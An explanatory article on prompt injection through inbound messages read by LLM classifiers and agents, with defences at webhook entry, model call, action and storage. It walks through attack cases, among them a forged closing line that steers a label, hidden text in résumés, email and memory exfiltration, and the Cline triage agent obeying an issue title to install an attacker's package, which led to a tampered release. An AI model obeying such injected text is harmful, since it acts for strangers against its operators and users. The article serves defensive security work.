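# Prompt Injection Through Inbound Messages Read by Language-Model Classifiers

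## How a message from outside can steer a language model

Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that makes the model do what the author of that text wants instead of what the system's operator wants. A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Many companies now use language models to sort inbound messages and trigger other software. Inbound messages are text that reaches a system from outside, such as emails, web forms, support tickets and issue reports. Anyone who guesses that a model will read their message can include sentences meant for the model.

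### A support address with 10,000 messages a day

A company's support address might receive 10,000 messages a day. The company's mail provider converts each email into a structured record and sends it to a web address the company has chosen. This kind of HTTP request, which one service sends to another when an event occurs, is called a webhook, and its body is called the payload. Postmark's *Inbound webhook* documents one commercial provider's format. The sender, subject and body text arrive in separate fields, so the company's code can easily tell them apart.

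The code passes the subject and body to an LLM classifier, a language model that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. The labels here are billing, refund request, technical fault, abuse report and other. Ordinary code reads the label and puts the message in the matching queue. Later in the process, an agent, which is a language model that can call tools to do things such as send mail or change records, drafts replies to customers. It also keeps notes on each customer and rereads them when that customer next writes.

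This is an ordinary set-up, and Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes nearly the same classifier. The program inserts the ticket's text into a template of fixed instructions, between two tags that mark it as the customer's request. The model writes out some reasoning and a label, and a few lines of code extract the label. Anthropic gives 90 to 95 percent as the usual industry target for correct routing. At 10,000 messages a day, a system that meets this target still sends 500 to 1,000 to the wrong queue without any attack. A hijack, which is a call where injected text changes the answer to the one the attacker wants, is easy to miss among that many errors. Hijacked messages differ from ordinary errors in that they go to the queue the attacker chose rather than being scattered across the queues.

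### One sequence of tokens

The separation of the payload ends when the code fills the gap in the template. Software splits the resulting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model uses the whole row of numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer row. The label "billing" is a short continuation to which the model gave a high probability.

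Developers rarely see the sequence of tokens that a chat model reads. They supply a list of messages, each with a role, such as "system" for the operator's instructions or "user" for whatever a person has typed. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows that software then joins the list into one string, with marker tokens where the messages meet, so the chat "is still just a sequence of tokens". Each model learns its markers in training. Two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

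Some developers also train their models to follow a ranking of roles. OpenAI's documented ranking for its open gpt-oss models puts system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages, with tool output last. No separate component checks the answer against that ranking, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on the role its markers assign. Roles cannot help in Anthropic's example because the template and the ticket are in the same user message.

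In a harmless example, a customer writes that the export button has failed since Tuesday's update, which is plainly a technical fault. The message ends by stating that the support team has already checked it and filed it under billing. This last line contains no command, code or hidden characters, but it links the message to one of the operator's five labels, which are also in the model's input. That makes "billing" a more likely continuation. Whether it becomes the most likely one depends on the model and the wording. *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a closing note of this kind moved a sports article from Sports, at probability 1.00, to World, at 0.80.

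The operator cannot fix this by telling the model to ignore what the message says, because the label has to depend on it. When a customer writes that their question is about a bill, that is good evidence the classifier should use. The forged line gives bad evidence in the same form. The model could tell the two apart only by knowing whether the support team filed anything, which is recorded in the company's database and not in the tokens the model reads.

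Developers try to mark where the instructions end and the data begins. *Ticket routing* uses tags; others add role labels, or a warning that the text below comes from a stranger. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practice that does "not create a hard security boundary". *ASIDE* (2025) builds on earlier tests by Zverev and colleagues, who found that no model reliably kept instructions and data apart, and that neither prompt wording nor further training was enough to fix this. It proposes changing the model's architecture so that each token gets one of two numerical representations, depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or to the data. Models with this change score better on separation tests, but it does not guarantee separation, and a company that rents its model over the network cannot change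 the model's architecture.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, was asked to translate a sentence but instead obeyed an instruction inside it. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Simon Willison (2022) proposed calling this "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

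SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A careless program builds a command by pasting text a visitor typed, such as a username, into the middle of a template. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command of their own, the quotation mark ends the username early and the database runs the visitor's command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder for the username and sending the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as a command.

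Willison hoped for a model that would work like a parameterised SQL query, accepting the instructions in one parameter and the untrusted text in another. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had two such inputs, and that text in the second could still take over. Separate inputs achieve little if the software then joins them into one sequence. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat" the new attack. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

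On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argued that the comparison is dangerous because people who know SQL injection expect a similar fix for prompt injection, a mistake he had seen experienced security professionals make. A database engine executes commands and stores data or uses it in queries, so a defence can enforce a distinction that already exists. Inside a language model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training models to prioritise instructions and highlighting the data all try to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. He thought that probably no defence would ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

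David C also compared the language model to a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer powers manipulates into using its powers on their behalf. The agent at the support address fits this description because it can change customer records and reads email from strangers who cannot. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so its operator has to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and should consider another tool if the remaining risk is too great for the system. He also feared that prompt injection would repeat the history of SQL injection. SQL spread through the web before most sites had defences, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults arrived only after a decade of break-ins.

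*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* focuses on the lack of separation between instructions and data, but the comparison also fails for a second reason. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other institutions, points out that an agent often should follow instructions it encounters while working. For example, a customer might ask the company to send its reply to a different address. The agent should usually follow that instruction, even though it arrives inside the data. Perfectly separating instructions from data would only establish that the request came from the customer. Somebody would still have to decide whether this customer may redirect this reply. SQL's designers never faced this question because a username in a database query is never a legitimate instruction.

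Not every attempt succeeds. Willison (2026) reported on a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, and make it leak a secret. Nobody succeeded in some 6,000 attempts. Training against injection evidently makes such attacks much harder. The result transfers poorly to the support address, though, because the assistant's instructions expressly forbade revealing credentials in response to anything in an email, and a request for credentials is conspicuous. A false remark about billing is neither forbidden nor conspicuous. Willison still advised against putting a model where an injection could do irreversible damage, since thousands of failures do not rule out a cleverer attempt.

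### Three kinds of damage

In the first examples from 2022, the attacker typed straight into the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which a third party writes text that the model reads while working for someone else. This form threatens a support address because email can carry the text, as can web pages. The paper listed automated spam detection, which is an LLM classifier with two labels, among the possible targets. Greshake and colleagues tested the attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own chat program, built on GPT-4 with mock tools for mail, search and memory. They showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. The models they used are long out of date, but the routes they mapped are still in use.

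The mildest result is a wrong label. David C's illustration was a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. Ten months later, the security firm Barracuda described a real-world example in which a résumé's hidden text asked for a score of ten out of ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. At the support address, a sender might disguise a complaint as a refund request because refunds have the shorter queue. The harm is limited to what the code does with the label. If the code only sorts messages, a clerk can move the message back.

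An inbound message can do more harm if the model that sorts it also has tools, because the model can then take a wrong action. Cline, a coding assistant, used an agent to triage issue reports, which anyone could open in its public code repository. As Willison recounts, the title of each report went into the agent's instructions, and the agent had permission to run commands. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that a title could make the agent install a package of the attacker's choosing. The triage job held no important passwords, but it shared a cache with the job that published new releases, and through that cache an attacker could reach the publishing credentials. Cline was slow to act on Khan's report. An anonymous attacker then released a tampered version of the product, which did no more than install an extra program. A case closer to the support address involved Superhuman's email assistant.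 A user asked it to summarise recent mail, and one hostile message made it send the content of dozens of other emails to a form that the attacker controlled.

Lasting changes to stored data are the hardest to notice. In stored prompt injection, the system saves injected text, or something derived from it, which then influences a later model call. Greshake and colleagues gave their chat program a simple memory and exposed it to an injection that made it save part of the attack there. After a reset, the program behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the injected behaviour came back. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a later attack on a real product, the ChatGPT app for macOS, in which text in a document or web page planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to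 the attacker's server. The support agent's notes are also a memory of this kind. A message in March could leave a note that a customer has standing approval for refunds, and a reply drafted in April could rely on that note even though nothing is wrong with the April message itself.

### Four points of defence

The operator of such a system can intervene at entry, at the model call, at the action and at storage.

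When a message arrives, the receiving code decides which requests to accept and which fields to pass on. A signature check at this point can prove that the mail provider sent the payload, but not that the customer's text is honest. At the model call, the operator chooses what other text goes into the model's input with the message and which answers the code will accept. Defenses at these two points reduce hijacks but don't eliminate them. If ten messages a day carry injected text and nine of them fail, one a day still gets the label its author wanted, and an attacker can try again by sending another email.

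The harm a successful hijack can do depends on what actions the system can take. David C wanted designers to concentrate on limiting those actions with fixed rules in ordinary code, which apply whatever the model answers. He passed on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, a stranger's email can prompt the support agent to draft a reply but cannot make it change another customer's record. However, a useful reply often needs order data that the sender could not look up unaided, and each exception made to provide it gives some of the agent's power to whoever writes in.

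When the agent stores notes, the operator controls what it may write and whether each note includes its provenance, a record of the message it came from. Without that record, a company that discovers in April that a message from March was hostile has no way to find the notes the agent wrote from it.

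## Receiving a webhook and deciding which fields to trust

Anyone who learns the support company's webhook URL can send it a forged request that names any sender and contains any text. The webhook handler, the code that receives these requests, therefore has to verify that each one came from the mail provider before other software acts on it.

Providers make this possible by signing their requests, and for a long time each designed its own method. Standard Webhooks' *The Webhook Standard* presents a common scheme, steered by engineers from Zapier, Twilio, Svix and other companies. OpenAI and others have adopted it. GitHub and the payment company Stripe have their own schemes, which differ in ways that sometimes matter. Suppose the support company's mail provider uses the common scheme.

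### Computing the signature

The provider and the company share a secret, a long random string that nobody else should have. The provider computes a short code, the signature, from the secret and the message, and sends it in a request header. The handler recomputes the signature with its own copy of the secret. If the two signatures match, whoever sent the request knew the secret.

Nearly all providers compute the code with HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) and SHA-256. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns a string of any length into 256 bits, and a change to one letter of the input scrambles the whole result. HMAC applies it twice:

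HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is SHA-256, m is the message, and K is the secret padded with zero bytes to a length of 64 bytes. The sign ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The constants ipad and opad are the hexadecimal bytes 36 and 5c, each repeated 64 times. Hashing the secret and the message together only once would be unsafe, because with SHA-256 someone who had seen one valid code could work out the code for a longer message that began with the same text, without knowing the secret. The second hash prevents this.

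GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* provides a test case with the 26-byte secret "It's a Secret to Everybody" and the 13-byte payload "Hello, World!". The handler pads the secret with 38 zero bytes to reach 64, then combines it with ipad, which changes the first byte, the letter I, from 49 in hexadecimal to 7f. The first hash covers the resulting 64 bytes followed by the payload, and produces 32 bytes. The second covers the padded secret combined with opad, followed by those 32 bytes. A correct implementation produces a result that begins 757107ea and ends 8b043e17.

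GitHub signs only the body. The common scheme signs the event's ID, a timestamp and the body, joined by full stops, as Svix's *What is a webhook signature?* explains. For an email that arrived at 9:00 UTC on 3 March 2026, the signed string might begin like this, with the time in seconds since the start of 1970:

`msg_7f3a.1772528400.{"from":"ana@example.com","subject":"Export button`

According to Zapier's documentation, the secret arrives as a prefix followed by encoded text, and the handler has to remove the prefix and decode the rest before using it as the key. People who write the check themselves can get this wrong.

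### The handler, step by step

The handler first reads the raw bytes of the body, up to a size limit. Many web frameworks parse the body before the developer's code runs, and serializing it again can change the spacing or the order of the fields, which makes a genuine event fail the signature check. Svix says this is the usual reason valid requests fail.

Next the receiver recomputes the signature and stops if the check fails. A Ruby example in Stripe's documentation does not stop when the check fails. It parses the body into an event before checking the signature, and on failure it sets an error status but does not return, so it handles the unverified event and then reports success. Another Ruby example further down the same page does return.

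The comparison should take the same time whatever the two codes contain. An ordinary comparison stops at the first character that differs, so a wrong guess takes slightly longer to fail if its first characters are correct. A forger who could measure this difference precisely enough would find a 64-character hexadecimal code one character at a time, with at most 16 guesses for each, or 1,024 in all. Network delays make the difference hard to measure, but programming languages supply a constant-time comparison function, so the precaution takes one line of code.

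The timestamp protects against replay, in which an attacker captures a genuine request and sends it again. Svix's code rejects any request whose timestamp is more than 300 seconds from the receiver's clock, and Stripe's libraries use the same tolerance by default. A copy of the 9:00 email sent at 9:10 is 600 seconds old and fails. If the attacker changes the timestamp, the old signature no longer matches, because it covers the timestamp too. Stripe warns against setting the tolerance to zero, which turns the check off in its libraries.

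A copy sent within five minutes still passes the timestamp check, and providers also resend events themselves. OpenAI's *Webhooks* describes retries for up to 72 hours when the receiver does not confirm an event. Stripe retries for up to three days and creates a new timestamp and signature for each attempt, so a late retry also passes. The handler therefore keeps a list of the event IDs it has accepted and discards repeats. The list has to go back 30 days, because a developer can resend a Stripe event by hand for that long. At 10,000 messages a day, that is about 300,000 IDs, which fit in a small database table. Without the list, a repeated refund request could lead to two refunds. An injected message would also get a second chance to fool the classifier, because a model that samples its tokens may answer the same text differently.

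GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* recommends using the delivery ID to protect against replay, but that ID is sent in a header and GitHub's signature covers only the body. An attacker who captured a delivery could resend it with a new ID and the signature would still match. A handler can detect this by also storing the signatures it has accepted, because the same body and secret always produce the same signature.

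The handler parses the body only at this point and compares it with a schema, which lists the expected fields, their types and their maximum lengths. It should check the event type first, since GitHub adds new types and actions over time. It should drop unknown fields instead of passing them to the model. Messages over the length limit are better sent to a person than cut short, because a sender who knows where the cut falls can choose which part the model reads. The schema can limit the subject line to, say, a string of at most 500 characters, but an injected instruction easily fits within that.

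Finally, the handler puts the event in a queue, returns a success code and leaves the model call to a separate program. OpenAI counts a delivery as failed if it gets no response within a few seconds, and a model call can take longer. The handler should save the event ID and the queue entry in a single database transaction. If it saved the ID first and crashed before saving the queue entry, it would discard the provider's retry as a duplicate and the customer's email would be lost.

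Some providers don't sign their webhooks and instead offer a password or key in a header. Svix points out that this shows who is calling but doesn't protect the body against changes or stop a replay.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the mail provider, or someone who has stolen the secret, sent the payload and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not identify who wrote the text inside. When a stranger opens an issue in a public GitHub repository, GitHub copies the title the stranger typed into an event and signs the event, so the signature is valid even if the title contains an injection.

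GitHub's *Script injections* lists the parts of an event to treat as potentially untrusted, including titles, bodies, labels, names, email addresses and branch names. GitHub Security Lab says that most people understand the danger of titles and comments, but fewer think of branch names or email addresses. Both sources give an example of a valid branch name that contains a working command, so a field that looks like an identifier may still hold text that a stranger chose.

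Some fields do record what the provider itself knows. GitHub knows which account opened an issue because that account had logged in, so a developer can trust the account number as much as GitHub's login. However, the "sender" of some events is a placeholder account called ghost, and GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* tells developers not to assume that the field always identifies the person who caused the event.

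For the support address, the fields divide as follows.

| Field | Who controls it | What may rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Event ID | The mail provider | Discarding repeats; tracing notes and decisions back to the message |
| Receipt time | The mail provider's clock (the date written in the email is the sender's) | Reply deadlines, refund periods |
| Sender address | The sender, within limits that email authentication sets | Finding a customer record after a DMARC pass; never approving a payment or a change of address by itself |
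| Display name | The sender, without limits | Display to a clerk, next to the full address |
| Subject | The sender | The classifier, as evidence for a label |
| Body | The sender, or whoever wrote text that the sender pasted in | The classifier, as evidence for a label |
| Quoted thread | The sender, who can edit every line | Nothing; the company's own records hold the real thread |
| Attachment text | The sender, or the author of a document that the sender forwards | The classifier, if the label depends on it; otherwise only a person |

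The quoted thread is the easiest of these to misjudge, because it looks like the company's own writing. A sender can add a sentence to an old reply so that the support team seems to have promised a refund. An honest sender can also pass on hostile text, for instance when a customer forwards a suspicious invoice and asks whether it is real, and checks on the sender don't catch this. A label that the classifier produces from the subject and body is no more trustworthy than they are.

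### What email authentication establishes about a sender

An email's sender can write any address in the "From" line. Three systems use records that a domain's owner publishes in the Domain Name System (DNS) to make this forgery harder.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain list the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the machine connecting to it is on that list. It takes the domain from the return address that mail servers exchange among themselves. Readers normally don't see this address, and it may differ from the "From" line.

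DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a signature over a message's body and selected headers. The sending server makes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the public key that the signing domain publishes. The signing domain can differ from the one in the "From" line, so a fraudster can correctly sign a message with their own domain while the reader sees a bank's address.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties both checks to the address the reader sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner also publishes a request for how receivers should handle messages that fail, such as putting them in the spam folder or refusing them.

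A DMARC pass for ana@example.com therefore means that a server acting for example.com sent the message. Whether Ana wrote it depends on how well example.com authenticates its users and whether somebody has taken over her account. A domain that differs from example.com by one letter can pass with its own valid records. None of the three systems checks the display name or the text, so an attacker with an ordinary mail account can send an injection that passes all of them. Legitimate mail sometimes fails. Forwarding usually breaks SPF because a different server delivers the message, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks DKIM.

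The mail provider runs these checks when the email arrives, and the company sees only the result in the payload. Senders can add a header that reports a pass, so the handler should read the result its own provider added and ignore the others. An email can also name a separate reply address, so an agent answering a message about Ana's account should write to the address in Ana's record.

### Text that a clerk never sees

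The classifier may read different text from what a clerk sees on screen. Most emails contain their text twice, as plain text and as HTML, and the two versions don't have to match. Mail programs normally show the HTML. A sender can put an ordinary question in the HTML and an injection in the plain text. If the classifier reads the plain text because it is tidier, it will sort the message using text that the clerk hasn't seen.

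HTML can also hide text from the reader. Styles can shrink text to nothing, match its colour to the background or move it off the screen, and comments and image descriptions can hold text too. Simple HTML-to-text converters delete the tags and keep the words between them, including any hidden ones.

Normalisation converts every message into one standard form before a model reads it, and the most useful form is the text a person would have seen. To get it, the converter has to apply the styles first, for example by rendering the message in a browser engine without network access and keeping only the visible text. A simpler measure is to show clerks the same extracted text that the classifier read, so they can see any hidden sentences. Hidden text is not reliable proof of an attack, because ordinary newsletters hide a line of preview text for the inbox list.

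Unicode includes characters that do not appear on the screen, such as zero-width spaces, marks that reverse the direction of writing, and tag characters that mirror the Latin alphabet. A model can still receive them as tokens. Deleting all of them damages legitimate mail, because Persian uses a zero-width character inside words, many emoji consist of several symbols joined by another, and the flags of England and Scotland contain tag characters. A filter can remove tag characters everywhere except in flags and keep zero-width characters where a script or an emoji needs them.

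Unicode also defines a conversion called NFKC, which replaces decorative and full-width letters with ordinary ones. It helps with injections written in such letters, but it also turns 10² into 102, a serious change in a bill or fault report. One compromise is to give the classifier the converted text and keep the original for people and calculations.

Attachments raise the same problems and are harder to inspect. A PDF can contain white text or text beneath a picture, and text-extraction software collects all of it. A classifier may need to know only that a PDF is attached. But some customers write only "see attached", and those messages should go to a person because they have no content without the attachment. Removing the quoted thread can also remove necessary context. A reply such as "yes, please do" makes sense only with the question, which the code can fetch from the company's own records.

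The handler normalises the message after checking the signature, because changing the bytes first would make the check fail, and it keeps the original for later investigation. These steps do not remove an injection written in ordinary visible text, such as a closing remark claiming that the support team has already filed the ticket under billing.

### The Cline triage workflow

An attacker could target Cline's triage agent through an issue title, and the event that delivered the title would be genuine. *Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, 2026) dates the weakness to 21 December 2025, when the maintainers added the agent as a workflow, a job that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in a repository. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and its settings let any GitHub account trigger it and allowed it to run shell commands.

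The title in Khan's test imitated an error message and presented the attacker's package as a helper the agent needed before continuing. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline's repository but could lead to code in a stranger's copy of it. Installing the package ran a script inside it, so the model had no chance to inspect the script first. Khan tried this on a mirror of the repository, with his own API key, and the agent complied every time.

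The workflow itself could read the code, write on issues and use a key for Anthropic's API. The way to the publishing credentials led through the cache, a store of files that all the workflows on a repository's main branch share to save time on later runs. An attacker could not overwrite the entries in the cache. They could fill it with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, however, and since November 2025 GitHub has responded to that by deleting the oldest entries at once. The attacker could then save files of their own under the vacant names. At about 2:00 UTC Cline's nightly release job would load those files and run them with access to the tokens for publishing Cline. The nightly tokens also worked for the main product, because the extension marketplaces tie a token to the publisher and Cline used a single npm package for both kinds of release. (npm is the public registry for JavaScript software.)

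Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. He tried three more times, once by writing to Cline's chief executive, but got no substantive answer. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly jobs failed in a way that matched the traces of a cache-poisoning tool Khan had published. He made the weakness public on 9 February.

According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing tokens. It deleted the wrong npm token, but the management page then showed no active tokens, so the staff thought the work was done. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they held valid credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything. On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the surviving token to publish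 version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

The extra program this version installed was OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project. Apart from the line that installed it and the version number, the package matched the previous release byte for byte. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later, and its audit found no tampering with its code-editor extensions, which have millions of users. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, partly because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. The intruder could have used the same token to publish something much worse. Khan called an issue title the most obvious way in for the intruder but could not confirm it, and Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the workflow but does not identify an issue that did so.

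The checks in a webhook handler would not have stopped an attack like Khan's. The event was new and came from GitHub, and the title was a short visible string that would have passed a schema check and normalisation unchanged. Restricting the trigger to people with write access to the repository would have kept strangers out at the first step, but it would also have ended automatic triage of reports from the public.

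The next opportunity to stop the attack was the package installation. Khan recommended removing the model's shell and file-writing tools, which would have stopped it there even if the title had completely deceived the model. Rizwan reached the same view, writing that a shell in this position is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has since ruled out shell access for any future triage automation.

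After the installation, a release job that did not use the shared cache would have kept the attacker away from the tokens, and separate publishing accounts for nightly builds would have limited a theft to those builds. Testing the old npm token after its replacement would have shown that it still worked and prevented the release of 17 February. Cline now runs this test and has stopped using long-lived npm tokens. The earliest suspicious runs came 30 days after Khan's first report, so a quick response could have fixed the vulnerability before anyone is known to have used it.

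## Classifying each message in one call without memory

The webhook handler can't keep injected text out, so the model call has to limit what one hostile message can affect. At the support address, a program takes each normalised email from the queue and asks a model for one of five labels. A stateless single call limits the effect of a hostile message most, because the program calls the model once per email and sends only fixed instructions and that email.

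### What goes into the call

For the customer with the broken export button, the complete input might be:

```
Instructions, version 14. Choose the label that best fits the message.
billing: charges, invoices, payment methods
refund request: the customer wants money back
technical fault: something in the product does not work
abuse report: a complaint about another user's conduct
other: anything else
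Subject: Export button
Body: The export button has failed since Tuesday's update.
```

Every line above the subject stays the same for all messages until a staff member edits it and raises the version number. The last two lines hold one email. The program leaves out the customer's earlier emails, the support agent's notes, the labels of other messages, search results and descriptions of tools the model could call. It also requests an exact model version, so that a newer one doesn't replace it unnoticed.

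The model has no memory between calls. It computes its answer from the tokens in the current input and from its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from call to call. A chat program appears to remember a conversation because it resends the whole transcript with every turn. Some providers can store the transcript on their own servers, but the classifier's program should leave that option off.

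In symbols, the label of message number i is

label_i = f(s, m_i, r_i)

where f is the model, s the fixed instructions, m_i the message and r_i the random numbers that the software uses if it samples its tokens. No other message appears on the right-hand side. An attacker who sends a thousand hostile emails therefore can't change the label of Ana's, and a hijack ends with its own call, because the next message meets the same f and the same s. (Providers do process many calls side by side on one chip. This can shift the last decimal places of a probability, but it doesn't put one call's tokens into another's input.)

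The formula does not protect label_i from m_i, so a forged remark about billing can still change the label of the email that contains it. With isolation, the attacker only has to send a separate email for each label they want to change, and can change only the labels of their own emails. That removes most of the harm for a support queue. It helps a spam filter much less, since one mislabeled phishing email is enough to hurt the person who receives it.

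### A fixed list of answers

A closed label set is the fixed list of answers that the surrounding code accepts. There are two ways to enforce it, and they work well together.

The stricter way is constrained decoding. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 tokens. Before the software turns these scores into probabilities, it discards every token that could not begin or continue an answer on the list. If each label is a single token, such as one of the letters A to E, the model answers in one step. For a longer label such as "refund request", the software repeats the filtering at each token until only one label fits.

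*Look Here, Then Decide*, a study that uses small models to search code for security flaws, gives the usual way of turning the remaining scores into numbers, a softmax restricted to the labels' tokens. As *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) describes it, the probability of label k is

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_k is the label's score, the sum runs over the labels on the list, and T is the temperature, which makes the distribution flatter when it is high. Suppose the email about the export button gets a score of 4.0 for technical fault, 2.0 for billing, 1.0 for refund request, 0.5 for other and −1.0 for abuse report. With T = 1, technical fault has a probability of 0.82 and billing 0.11. Now the sender adds the forged remark, and the score for billing rises to 5.0. Billing gets 0.71 and technical fault 0.26. The answer is on the list and the attacker has won. Changing T would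 not help, because it never changes which label comes first.

Constrained decoding can also hide a failure. The model might otherwise have replied that the message was empty or unreadable, but the constraint makes it produce a label. The five label probabilities still add up to one, even if they totaled only 2 percent before filtering. If the provider exposes the unfiltered probabilities, the program can add up the five and treat a low total as a failed call. It should look up the labels by their token numbers, because many interfaces return only the few most likely tokens and may leave out a label. *Look Here, Then Decide* reports that a model with 31 billion parameters ranked the answer "No" below the top 20.

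The other way is to let the model write freely and have ordinary code reject any answer that isn't on the list. The code should compare the whole answer with each label. If it searches for a label anywhere in the answer, it will classify "This has nothing to do with billing" as billing. Many libraries ask the model again after an invalid answer. One from Stately retries twice by default when the model makes a choice the developer didn't list. Retries are an easy way to fix ordinary mistakes, but they also give a malicious message more chances to succeed. If an injection produces the attacker's label in 20 percent of calls and gibberish in the rest, three independent attempts raise its chance of success to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

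When the attempts run out, or the provider doesn't answer, the code assigns a default label. This should be a value that the model can't choose, such as "unsorted", and messages with that label should go to a human clerk. If failed messages went to the refund queue instead, an attacker could get a message there just by making the classifier fail, without having to make it choose the refund label. Keeping "unsorted" separate from "other" also lets the operators count failures. A sudden rise means an outage, a faulty update, or somebody flooding the clerks with messages that the classifier can't handle.

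### How much an attacker can pass through a label

The number of possible answers limits how much information a hostile message can send onward through the classifier. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Five labels therefore carry at most about 2.3 bits.

If the company instead asked for a 200-token summary of each email, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would allow 100,000²⁰⁰ possible summaries. Each summary could then carry up to 200 × log₂ 100,000, or about 3,300 bits, over 1,400 times as much as the label.

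Both figures are upper limits, because most sequences of 200 tokens are nonsense and a model that summarises an honest email picks its own words. But a hostile email can get the model to copy a sentence into the summary, and 200 tokens are enough for a web address, a false promise or an instruction to the next model that reads it. The attacker can only use the label to select one of five phrases that the operator wrote.

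Returning probabilities along with the label lets the sender pass a little more information through the classifier. Five probabilities rounded to two decimal places can take about 4.6 million different combinations, which is 22 bits. Code that only compares the highest one with a threshold reduces this to a single bit on top of the label. Written reasoning, as in Anthropic's ticket-routing example, may well improve accuracy, but it lets far more information through because it is free text that the sender could have shaped. The program can read the label and discard the reasoning. If it instead attaches the reasoning to the ticket, the sender is no longer limited to passing 2.3 bits to the clerks or support agent who read it.

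The ceiling doesn't measure how much damage each bit does. If the label "refund request" set off an automatic payment, those 2.3 bits would cost the company money. The ceiling also applies only to software that receives just the label. The support agent that drafts replies reads the original email, so the sender's full text reaches it whatever the classifier answers. To extend the ceiling to later steps, designers use arrangements such as the map-reduce pattern, in which a separate model call handles each item and passes on only a restricted result.

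### Jev and its imitators

For a few years, developers built such classifiers by making text-writing models give short answers. In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe AI began selling Jev, a typed decision model that returns only a choice, a score or a yes/no probability. Jev opened to early users on 15 September. Its founder, Almeida (2026), summed it up in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out", where "state" means whatever text or data the questions are about.

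*Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) explains the three types of question. A choice question offers named options and returns a probability for each. A score question describes a series of levels and returns a number on that scale. A yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls a "noul" after the Bernoulli distribution, gives a statement and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true.

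Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), a third-party guide, records a real request much like those sent to the support address. A customer complains that a third payout in a week has bounced with an error code and that two contractors need their money by Friday. Jev chose billing from four teams with probability 0.97. It gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needs a reply today and 0.07 that the customer is requesting a refund. On a four-step scale from calm to angry, it gave "frustrated" the highest probability, 0.66, and the average was 2.34, counting calm as 0 and angry as 3. The four answers took 0.45 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model that writes text, took 1.38 seconds and returned a bulleted list for the code to parse.

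Jev fits the stateless design closely. The developer supplies the state with each request, and the model keeps no memory between requests, as Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* notes. TypeSafe capped the input at 64,000 tokens because the model is less reliable on longer inputs, according to TypeSafe AI's *Jev*. Developers can now lift the cap with an experimental setting, but a classifier of single emails has no reason to use it. The company also states that it doesn't train on customers' queries. This matters for the guarantee in the formula above, because training on those queries would let strangers' messages gradually change f for every customer.

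Isolating messages from one another in Jev takes a separate request for each message. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* states that the model evaluates every question in a request in isolation, and Hume (2026), in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, reached the same conclusion from 10,000 external test calls. But the questions share one state, which may be a list of texts. If a developer put ten emails in the state and asked one question about each, the model would have all ten emails in view when answering each question, including any hostile one.

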